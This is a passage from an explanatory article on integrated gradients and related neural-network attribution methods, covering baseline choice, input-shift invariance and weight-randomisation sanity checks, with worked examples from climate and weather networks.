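# How integrated gradients and related attribution methods fail, with cases from geoscience

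## How integrated gradients explains a prediction

Integrated gradients explains a single prediction of a neural network by giving each input a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the prediction relative to a reference input, called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and applied it to networks that recognised objects in photographs, graded eye disease from retinal scans, classified questions, translated sentences and screened molecules. Geoscientists have since used it and related attribution methods to find out what networks trained on weather, climate and ocean data rely on.

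A conventional weather model consists largely of equations for physical processes, which a scientist can read. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a large set of examples. Usually nobody writes the physics in, and a scientist cannot tell by inspecting the trained weights why a given input led to a given output. Attribution methods divide one of the trained network's outputs among its inputs, without changing the network, and each input's share is its score. When the inputs are values on a grid, such as sea surface temperatures around the globe, researchers plot the scores on that grid to make an attribution map.

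### Sensitivity and contribution

Let F be the function that a trained network computes, with inputs x₁ to xₙ and a single number as output. In a climate network, the inputs might be temperature anomalies (departures from the average for the time of year) in several hundred ocean cells, and the output might be the rainfall anomaly in one region. The gradient of F is the list of its partial derivatives, ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each derivative is the network's sensitivity to xᵢ, meaning how much the output changes per unit of change in xᵢ when the change is very small and the other inputs stay fixed. The gradient takes little computation, because the software that trains networks already calculates gradients in one backward pass through the layers. Meteorologists were familiar with this kind of quantity long before they used neural networks. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for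 Geoscientific Regression* that it is the counterpart of adjoint sensitivity, which forecasters compute from physical models to find where a small change in the starting state would most alter the forecast.

A linear model with two inputs shows how sensitivity differs from contribution. Suppose the predicted rainfall anomaly is 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, and one patch of ocean (x₁) is 3 degrees warmer than average while another (x₂) is 0.1 degrees warmer. The gradient is 0.5 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so the output is four times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁. But x₁ contributes 1.5 of the predicted 1.7, and x₂ only 0.2. The gradient would be the same on a day when both patches were at their average temperature and contributed nothing. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) presents a synthetic climate task in which the true contributions are known.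 On that task, gradient maps had an average correlation of almost zero with the true contributions, compared with about 0.8 for integrated gradients.

In a nonlinear network there is a further difficulty, since the gradient describes the function only at one point. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one input:

$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks, returns its argument when the argument is positive and zero otherwise. F therefore rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and stays at 1 beyond that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must account for the whole rise because it is the only input. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero because the function is flat there, and multiplying the gradient by the input still gives zero. This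 condition is called saturation. A rainfall network whose output levels off once the ocean is warm enough would behave the same way, and its gradient map would be blank over the warm water that had raised the prediction.

### The formula

Integrated gradients avoids the flat spot by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. For a baseline x′ and an input x, the attribution of input i is

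$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is the point a fraction α of the way along the straight line from baseline to input. The integral is the average gradient with respect to input i along that line, and the factor in front is the change in input i from its baseline value. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full rise in the output.

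Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each step requires one gradient calculation. With five steps the saturation example gives 0.8 instead of 1, and with 51 steps it gives 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though their highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′), and to take more steps if they don't.

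The check works because of a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over all inputs of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in the output, and integrating each term separately gives the attribution for that input, so the attributions add up to the total change.

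Because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, an input that equals its baseline gets an attribution of zero, however steep the gradient. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) found that attribution maps for photographs mostly failed to highlight dark objects when the baseline was black. Similarly, on a map of temperature anomalies with a baseline of zero, an ocean cell at its seasonal average gets no attribution. Whether that is a defect depends on what the attribution map is for, since there may be nothing to explain about a cell at its average.

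Integrated gradients also does not entirely remove the problem of saturation. The flat part of the line adds nothing to the average when there is only one input, but with many inputs the output can stay level while large individual gradients cancel one another, and all of them still enter the attributions. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of the noise in integrated gradients maps for image classifiers to these flat stretches. In one of its examples, the output rises from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the line, but the ordinary formula gives each step in the remaining four fifths the same weight as a step in the first. The paper's variant multiplies each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point.

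### The axioms behind it

Sundararajan and colleagues started from properties that any attribution method should have, which they called axioms, and looked for a method that has them. They had considered experimental tests, such as altering the highest-scoring pixels of a photograph and measuring how far the output drops, but concluded that none could separate a bad method from a bad network or from damage done by the test itself. A photograph with altered pixels resembles nothing in the training data, so the output may drop for that reason alone. They also did not choose the formula because its maps looked right, since a strange map may be accurate if the network relies on strange evidence.

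One is the sensitivity axiom, which says that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. The name is confusing because the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity in the ordinary sense, violates the axiom, as the saturation example shows. A companion axiom requires an attribution of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on.

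Implementation invariance demands that two networks with identical outputs for every possible input receive identical attributions, whatever their inner workings. Training can arrive at different weights for the same function depending on the random starting point, and an explanation of the function should not change with them. The 2017 paper gives a pair of small networks as a test case:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

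$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Two networks subtract 1 at different points in their calculations but always return the same output. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both return 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks, because it uses only the gradients of the overall function.

Completeness, the third requirement, matters most when the output is a physical quantity. If a network predicts a temperature in degrees, complete attributions are also in degrees, and they add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. Completeness implies the sensitivity axiom, because when only one input differs from the baseline, the entire difference must be attributed to that input.

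Any smooth path from baseline to input, not only a straight line, gives a method that is complete and implementation-invariant. Sundararajan and colleagues borrow a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, where the function is the cost of a project and the attributions are each participant's share of it. According to the theorem, methods that follow a path, or average over several paths, are the only ones that have both properties, give unused inputs a score of zero, and are linear, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal attributions to two inputs that have equal values and play interchangeable roles. Economists had known the resulting formula since 1974 as the Aumann–Shapley method.

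In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) caution that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also do not specify the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser. The atmosphere and the ocean have no obvious equivalent.

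### Three related methods

Input times gradient is the simplest attribution method, and computes xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this is exactly each input's contribution, as in the rainfall example. In a nonlinear network, the products add up to a first-order approximation of the difference between the prediction and the output for an all-zero input, so the method has a baseline of zero even though the user never chooses one. It equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline and a single step, and it fails on the saturation example. Zero represents the average climate if the data are anomalies, but an Earth at freezing point everywhere if they are temperatures in Celsius.

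Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the prediction and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed it for image classifiers. The basic rule, LRP-z, divides the relevance R of each unit j among the units i that feed it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

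Here zᵢⱼ is the signal from unit i to unit j, and zⱼ is the total that unit j receives, including its constant term. If a unit with relevance 2 receives signals of 3 and −1, which total 2, the rule passes back 3 and −1. When positive and negative signals nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares can grow without limit, so other rules modify the fraction. The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule drops the negative signals, and would pass back 2 and 0 in the same example. Two studies that both report "LRP" may therefore have used different rules. Mamalakis and colleagues note that LRP-z gives the same result as input times gradient in networks built from ReLU units. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves further conditions under which LRP, input times gradient and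 integrated gradients give the same or similar results. Outside those conditions, LRP can violate implementation invariance. The version that Sundararajan and colleagues tried gave different attributions for the equivalent networks f and g.

SHAP is a group of methods, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, that estimate Shapley values. The Shapley value comes from a 1953 result in game theory on how to divide a joint payoff among players. Applied to a network, the procedure begins with every input at its baseline and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, noting how much the output moves at each switch. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

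$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

In this formula π runs over the n! possible orders, P is the set of inputs that come before i in a given order, and v is the output when only the inputs in the set have their actual values. Shapley values are complete, and SHAP also satisfies implementation invariance, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). They can still differ from integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero for both inputs and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits x₁ with the whole output, since x₁ is the smaller value all along the line. The Shapley value gives each input half, because the output rises only when whichever input is second in the order takes its actual value. Sundararajan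 and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

Computing exact Shapley values for n inputs takes about 2ⁿ evaluations of the network, which becomes infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, so SHAP has to approximate them for a global map. SHAP also evaluates the network on mixtures that take some grid cells from the actual state and the rest from the baseline. These mixtures are often off-distribution, meaning unlike any state in the training data, and may be impossible in nature. The straight line in integrated gradients can also pass through unphysical states.

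### How geoscientists use the maps

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) identifies three uses of explainable AI in the geoscience literature: deciding how far to trust a model, improving one that performs poorly, and learning new science.

Networks can be hard to trust because they can be right for the wrong reasons. Researchers often cite Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its audience's reactions. In 2021, Keys and colleagues trained a network to estimate human pressure on the land from satellite images, then used LRP to examine places where the estimate had risen. In part of Texas, the LRP map highlighted wind farms built since the earlier image, which suggested that the estimate had risen for the right reason.

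The clearest example of using attributions to repair a network comes from chemistry. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. They traced this to a flaw in the network's architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms and atom pairs. In geoscience, attributions more often guide the choice of inputs. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2022 air pollution study by Kim and colleagues in which a small subset of the variables and time steps accounted for about 80% of the LRP relevance. A network retrained on that subset alone lost no significant skill.

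The most ambitious use of attribution maps is to form hypotheses about the Earth. In 2021, Toms and colleagues trained networks on climate model simulations to predict land temperatures years ahead from the state of the ocean. For Central America, the LRP maps highlighted water off the east coast of Japan, an unexpected connection. Such a map can prompt a physical investigation, but it cannot establish a mechanism, because the network learned only statistical associations.

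### Faithfulness, physics and the question asked

Between the patch of water off Japan and a claim about climate lie three separate questions.

An attribution map is faithful if it reflects what the trained network computes, whether or not the network is right about the world. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the axioms rule out artefacts of the method. However, the axioms are conditions on a formula, and a formula can meet them and still average in gradients from inputs that were not in the network's training data.

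Even a perfectly faithful attribution map doesn't show that the network has learned the real process. If the network relies on an accidental correlation, the map will show that correlation. Accurate forecasts don't show that the network has learned the process either. Higgs and colleagues argue that where errors grow slowly, many incorrect patterns of sensitivity can still produce accurate forecasts.

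An attribution map divides the difference between one prediction and the prediction at a baseline among the inputs. A scientist who looks at the water off Japan on the map may want to know whether Central America would warm if that water did, but that is a question about an intervention on the climate, which an attribution does not measure. The scientist also needs a baseline that gives the intended comparison, because the attributions depend on it. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the function is x₁ × x₂ and both inputs equal 1. Integrated gradients credits each input with one half from a baseline of (0, 0) and credits x₂ with everything from a baseline of (1, 0), and both results are correct for their baselines.

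## How the baseline changes the explanation of a global temperature prediction

The choice of baseline can change which regions of the Earth stand out on an attribution map, even when the network and the input stay the same. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed this with a small network that estimates global warming from one year's temperature map. They argued that geoscientists had overlooked the problem, since papers in the field typically did not discuss the baseline.

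### One prediction and four baselines

The experiment uses 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model, CESM2. The simulations share external influences, including volcanic eruptions, solar radiation and greenhouse gases, which follow a high-emissions scenario from 2015. They differ in their natural fluctuations, such as the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO), which warms and cools the eastern tropical Pacific every few years. Averaging across the simulations cancels most of these fluctuations and leaves the forced temperature, the part the external influences determine.

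The network's input is a map of annual mean temperature in 10,512 grid cells from a single simulation. It predicts the forced global mean temperature for that year, so it has to filter out natural fluctuations in the map. It has two hidden layers, with eight and five ReLU units. Mamalakis and colleagues trained it on 70 of the simulations, and its average error on the other ten was 0.068°C.

They then explained the prediction for one map, from the year 2022 in the 80th simulation. The network predicted 15.4°C, which was almost exactly correct. They computed attributions with integrated gradients and with Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP that approximates Shapley values for small parts of a network and passes them back layer by layer. Both methods are complete, so each method's attributions add up to 15.4°C minus the network's output at the baseline.

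| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Sum of attributions | Where the largest attributions lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in every cell | about 0°C | +15.4°C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

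The Himalayas are among the most important regions when the baseline is the climate of the 19th century or the late 21st century, but not when it is zero. Much of the deep tropics stands out only when the baseline is zero.

The baseline probably changes the explanation through the two factors in the formula, which *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) treats separately. One is the input's distance from the baseline, and the other is the gradients accumulated along the path between them. Suppose the average gradient, in arbitrary units, is 1 for a tropical cell at 27°C and 5 for a mountain cell at 2°C, whichever baseline is used. With a baseline of 0°C, the tropical cell scores 27 and the mountain cell 10. With 1850–1880 temperatures as the baseline, the order reverses. If the tropical cell has warmed by 1 degree since then and the mountain cell by 1.5,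 they score 1 and 7.5. Annual temperatures in high mountains are often close to freezing, so a baseline of 0°C gives those cells a short distance and a low score.

The same reasoning applies to the high latitudes, which had warmed strongly since 1850–1880 but had negligible attributions. Because their temperatures were far from the baseline, the small attributions mean that the average gradient there was close to zero. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that temperatures in these regions fluctuate too much from year to year to be a reliable sign of forced warming.

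ENSO provides a better-supported case. The 2025 map contained a strong ENSO pattern, so it differed considerably from the 2022 map in the eastern tropical Pacific, but neither method highlighted that area. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to treat ENSO as natural fluctuation, as the task required. Someone who saw only the attribution map for the zero baseline, which highlighted the tropics, could easily have concluded the opposite. The conclusion about ENSO rests on one pair of years. A more direct test would be to add ENSO patterns to many maps and record the predictions.

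Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave nearly identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. This is weak evidence that the maps are right. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the agreement to the simple network and the nearly linear task, and in an exactly linear model both methods reduce to the same calculation. The agreement also shows that comparing methods with different baselines can mislead. A researcher who ran integrated gradients from zero and Deep SHAP from the 1850–1880 average would get two very different maps and might attribute the difference to the methods instead of the baselines.

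### The same problem in a linear model

The dependence on the baseline does not come from the complexity of neural networks. In a linear model, where the output is the sum of each input xᵢ times a weight wᵢ, it seems obvious that input i contributes wᵢxᵢ. But as Mamalakis and colleagues point out, that answer assumes a baseline of zero. The general answer is

$$w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

The model f = 2a + 3b outputs 11 when a = 4 and b = 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), where the output is 0, the attributions are 8 for a and 3 for b. From a baseline of (5, 0), where the output is 10, they are −2 and 3. The larger positive contributor, a, becomes a negative one because its value of 4 is above the first baseline's 0 but below the second's 5. Both results are exact, and anyone can read the model's weights, so a more transparent model or a more accurate attribution method would not settle which pair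 to report.

### Shifting the data without changing the predictions

A baseline of zero also depends on how the researcher has encoded the data. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this with a network that recognised handwritten digits. They added the same constant image m to every input, and compensated by changing the constant term b of each unit in the first layer:

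$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{\top} m$$

The second network receives shifted images and subtracts the shift before doing anything else, so its predictions and gradients are the same as the first network's. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanations should therefore also be the same, a requirement they call input invariance.

Their first shift subtracted 1 from every pixel, so values ran from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. Plain gradient maps did not change. The maps from input times gradient, LRP, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero did change, because zero meant black on the old scale and white on the new one. Integrated gradients gave the same map for both networks when the baseline was the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value moved from 0 to −1 along with the images.

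Converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin shifts climate data in the same way. A model that averages two cells, one at 27°C and one at −3°C, returns 12°C. Input times gradient assigns 13.5 to the warm cell and −1.5 to the cold one. If the inputs are in kelvin and the model subtracts 273.15 at the end, it still returns 12°C, but the scores become 150.1 and 135.1. The cold cell goes from slightly lowering the output to making up almost half of the total, because the implied baseline is now absolute zero rather than 0°C.

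Kindermans and colleagues also tested shifts that varied from pixel to pixel. When m was a checkerboard, its squares appeared in the integrated gradients maps for every baseline they tried, including the lowest pixel value, which was the same for the whole image and so could not vary with the pattern. In another test, they drew a cat and calculated the shift that would make input times gradient reproduce the drawing for a particular digit, limiting the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared in the explanation even though the network still classified digits as before. PatternAttribution, a related method that derives its reference point from correlations in the data, was unaffected in all these tests.

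The fault lies in applying a rule such as "use zero" without checking what zero stands for, not in the integral itself. If the researcher adds m to both the baseline and the input, the distances and all the gradients along the path stay the same, and integrated gradients gives identical maps for the two networks. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data first would undo the shifts they tested, but they don't consider this a general solution because it wouldn't undo other transformations.

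Geoscientists routinely subtract each grid cell's long-term average to obtain anomalies, which shifts the data by a different amount in each cell. Zero then stands for the average of the reference period, so two groups that subtract the 1961–1990 and 1991–2020 averages have different baselines even if both report "zero". A pattern left over from the average climate is harder to notice on a world map than a cat in the explanation of a digit, because it resembles geographic features.

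### A slightly wrong baseline

Nobody knows the correct attributions in the temperature experiment, so it cannot show whether a poor baseline makes an attribution map wrong or only different. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that the correct attributions would be known. The input images show coloured patches on a dark grey background with red, green and blue values of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. The network detects certain colours, counts the pixels of each and outputs which colour covers the largest area. Every pixel in a patch therefore matters equally, and the background does not matter.

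Zhang and colleagues scored each attribution map by its precision, the share of the total attribution that falls on pixels that matter, and its recall, how fully the map covers those pixels. They combined the two into an F1 score, which is high only if both are, and set the pass mark at 0.5. Integrated gradients passed with the background colour (20, 20, 20) as the baseline but failed with pure black (0, 0, 0), the default in many applications, because its precision was much lower. The two colours differ by less than 8% of the scale, which few people would notice on a screen. Occlusion, a method that covers parts of the image and measures the change in the output, also passed with the background colour and failed with black.

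The formula explains much of this. With the true background colour as the baseline, every background pixel must score zero because its distance from the baseline is zero. With black as the baseline, the distance is small but not zero, so any gradient accumulated along the path gives a background pixel some attribution. The network can also include erratic responses to colours outside its design, to imitate trained networks on off-distribution inputs. The path from black to dark grey passes through such colours.

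The test favours the correct baseline, which gives the method the location of the background in advance. It also uses hand-set weights and an arbitrary pass mark, and Zhang and colleagues say that passing does not prove a method faithful for other networks. The test matters for climate research because a small error in the baseline can be enough to spoil an attribution map, and a temperature field has no background colour to use as the correct baseline.

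### Averaging over many baselines

With any fixed baseline, integrated gradients gives zero attribution to inputs that equal their baseline values. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a network that predicts a patient's risk from measurements including blood sugar. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero it gets no attribution. Similarly, if a network predicts wildfires from monthly rainfall, a baseline of zero would give rainfall no attribution in a month without rain, even if the lack of rain raised the predicted risk.

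Their article compares several alternative baselines for photographs. The image that differs most from the input shares no pixels with it, but still contains a good deal of information about it, so it does not represent missing information. A blurred copy gives more attribution to fine detail, because blurring hardly changes smooth areas. Random noise can match some pixels by chance, and those pixels get no attribution.

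Expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, uses the training data instead. It draws many baselines x′ from a set D of training examples and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

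At each step, expected gradients picks one training example and one random point on the line between that example and the input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the example, and adds the product to a running average. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the training data. Each baseline comes from the training data, although the points in between may not resemble any training example. Expected gradients needs more samples than integrated gradients to reach completeness. Sturmfels and colleagues also ask whether it has "simply postponed the problem", since the user must now choose a set of baselines instead of one.

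Expected gradients averages the attributions from several baselines, so its results still depend on which baselines are chosen. If (0, 0) and (5, 0) are equally likely baselines for f = 2a + 3b at (4, 1), the average attributions are 3 for a and 3 for b. This differs from the result for either baseline alone and equals the result for the single baseline (2.5, 0). In any linear model, expected gradients gives the same attributions as integrated gradients from the average of the baselines, so an input at its average still scores zero. In a nonlinear model, an input at its average can have a nonzero score. For f = x² at x = 0, with equally likely baselines of −1 and 1, the attribution is −1. But the temperature network was close to linear, so expected gradients would probably have given much the same map as integrated gradients with the mean of the training data as the baseline.

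The result would also depend on which years the baselines covered. If they covered 1850 to 2100, the attributions would explain why the prediction for 2022 differs from an average that includes the hot decades at the end of the century. If they stopped in 2022, the average would be lower and the difference to explain would be larger, even with the same network, and few scientists would deliberately choose either comparison.

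Goh and colleagues suspect that no fixed baseline can suit every input and also lie close to the data. Black images and uniform noise are both outliers for a network trained on photographs, so they think neither gives a meaningful comparison. Their alternative, SmoothTaylor, makes many noisy copies of the input, multiplies the gradient at each copy by that copy's distance from the input, and averages the results. It needs no baseline, but the user has to choose the amount of noise. Rapid fluctuations in the gradient dominate the map if there is too little noise, and the underlying approximation is poor if there is too much. The attributions also explain only small variations around the input climate, rather than its difference from another climate.

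For weather and climate, Higgs and colleagues list three possible baselines, depending on the purpose: a long-term average for each day of the year, a reference forecast, or another simulation from the same ensemble. They warn that in a system with many variables, an average state may never occur. Another simulation of the same year would be physically consistent and have the same external influences, so the comparison would isolate natural fluctuations.

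Medical researchers have pursued a related idea with counterfactual baselines. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) defines a perfect counterfactual baseline as an input that produces a neutral prediction and differs from the actual input only in the features responsible for the prediction. All other features then get no attribution. The weakness of this approach is that whoever constructs the baseline has to decide which features to change, and so has already done much of the attribution.

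### Defining the baseline by the network's output

Mamalakis and colleagues distinguish between regression, where a network predicts a quantity, and classification, where it chooses among categories. They think a single neutral baseline should be enough for classification, because the categories already supply the comparison. Several recent methods define neutrality by the network's own output, so the user does not have to specify a neutral image.

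*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) looks for a baseline input to which the network assigns every class equal probability. In Tan's tests on one standard image network, a Gaussian noise baseline scored somewhat better than this one, but not significantly. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) also uses equal probabilities, but replaces the straight path between the baseline and the image. It represents each prediction by the square roots of its class probabilities. Their squares add up to 1, so every prediction is a point on a sphere, and the shortest route along the sphere from the actual prediction to equal probabilities is an arc. FRInGe places waypoints along this arc and changes the image in small steps so that the network's predictions follow them. At each step, it multiplies the gradient for each pixel by the change in that pixel. The sum of these products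 over all steps is the pixel's attribution.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six image classifiers. On five of the six, FRInGe had the highest average score for how well the size of the attributions matched changes in the network's confidence as pixels were restored. A method that blurs the image step by step did better on two other measures, possibly because the test removed pixels by blurring them.

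The new path has its own numerical problems. The procedure often stops before the altered image reaches equal probabilities, so the actual baseline is the image at which it stopped. On the ResNet-50 classifier, the sum of the attributions differed from the correct total by 42% on average. FRInGe also took 5 to 22 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps, and more than five minutes per image on the slowest network. A simplified version that considers only the predicted class against all the others avoids the calculation that takes the most compute.

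FRInGe would not have helped with the global temperature prediction, because a network that returns 15.4°C has no class probabilities to make equal, and no temperature represents the absence of information. *Self Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026) describes its method as free of baselines, but the method has the same limitation, since it alters the input until the network's confidence in its chosen class approaches zero. In regression, someone still has to choose what to compare the prediction with.

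### When a baseline is a scientific question

Mamalakis and colleagues consider the dependence on the baseline an advantage because a scientist can use different baselines to ask different questions. With each baseline, the question is why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than the temperature it predicts for that baseline.

This is convincing for the 1850–1880 baseline. Climate scientists want to know about warming since that period, the training data contain many maps from those years, and the network's output of 14.1°C is a meaningful estimate. The comparison with 2025 is also useful, because the two years differ in a known natural fluctuation that should not affect the network's prediction.

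However, the paper moves between two questions. The first is which features of the 2022 map made the network predict 15.4°C rather than 14.1°C. The second is which regions made 2022 warmer than 1850–1880, and the attributions do not answer it. The global mean is an average over the Earth's surface, so each region contributes to its rise in proportion to its area and its local warming. The high latitudes had warmed strongly and must have contributed, but they got almost no attribution because the network hardly used them. Someone who read the attribution map as showing where the warming happened would miss the regions where it was strongest.

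The zero baseline is harder to defend. Mamalakis and colleagues interpret its attribution map as a sign that the network has learned that the Earth cannot be at 0°C, because of the heat that sunlight and the greenhouse effect store in the tropics and subtropics. But the network received only temperatures, not sunlight or greenhouse gases. Its training data also included no map of zeros, so its output of about 0°C for that map is an extrapolation. Because the tropics are far from 0°C, even a modest gradient there would produce large attributions. The attributions add up correctly, but they give little reason to think the network learned anything about the Earth's heat balance.

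Users often don't choose the baseline, because input times gradient and the standard forms of LRP set it to zero automatically. Mamalakis and colleagues note that users are sometimes unaware of this in *Using different XAI baselines to answer different science questions* (2022), a conference abstract on the same experiment. A zero baseline can be reasonable if the inputs are anomalies from a suitable reference period, but it rarely is if they are temperatures in Celsius.

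Unless a paper reports the baseline in physical units and the network's output for that baseline, readers cannot tell whether a patch of tropical ocean stands out in the attribution map because the network is sensitive to it or because the water there is warm.

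## Sanity checks that randomise a network's weights

A network's predictions depend on its trained weights, so an attribution map that explains a prediction should change when someone replaces the weights with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests. ("Saliency map" is a general name for attribution maps and maps of gradients.) The tests can be run without knowing the correct attributions, which is why researchers still use them, most recently on an AI weather model. Researchers have disagreed from the start about what the results mean, and integrated gradients was one of the first methods they disagreed about.

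### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test starts from a trained network and an attribution map for one of its inputs. The researcher replaces the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values and computes the map again, then does the same for each layer below until the whole network is random. A second version randomises only one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others. If the map hardly changes, it is useless for finding faults in the network, because a network that had learned nothing would produce nearly the same map.

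The label test compares two networks of the same design, one trained on the correct labels and the other on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7. Large networks can memorise shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training data, but these networks did no better than guessing on new images. If the maps show how images relate to their correct labels, they should differ between the two networks, because the second could not learn that relationship.

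For photographs, Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a network trained to classify images from the ImageNet collection, and randomised it in 17 blocks. They ran both tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). Four measures of similarity served to compare the maps:

- Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, with the signs of the scores kept
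- the same correlation after taking absolute values, so that −3 ranks above 1
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the maps
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which compares the directions of edges in the maps

The comparison included several methods designed for images. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU unit during the backward pass. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the output of guided backpropagation.

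| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the outline of the object remains | Signs change, but the outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Map changes, but still highlights most of the digit |

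Guided Grad-CAM also failed the weight test. The guided backpropagation map for one network, which estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, looked almost the same after all the network's weights were randomised.

The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. On ImageNet, the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, as it did for the plain gradient. By the other three measures, the maps stayed similar to the original, and the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks had been randomised. Adebayo and colleagues therefore concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test and the two guided methods failed, but they gave no simple verdict on integrated gradients. They warned that an analyst who relied on visual inspection could mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels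 for a legitimate explanation.

### Why the input shows through

Integrated gradients and input times gradient both multiply a gradient by the input, or by its distance from the baseline. Even if the gradient is random, the product is large only where the input is far from its baseline. Suppose two networks with unrelated weights receive the same map of temperature anomalies in four ocean cells, with a baseline of zero:

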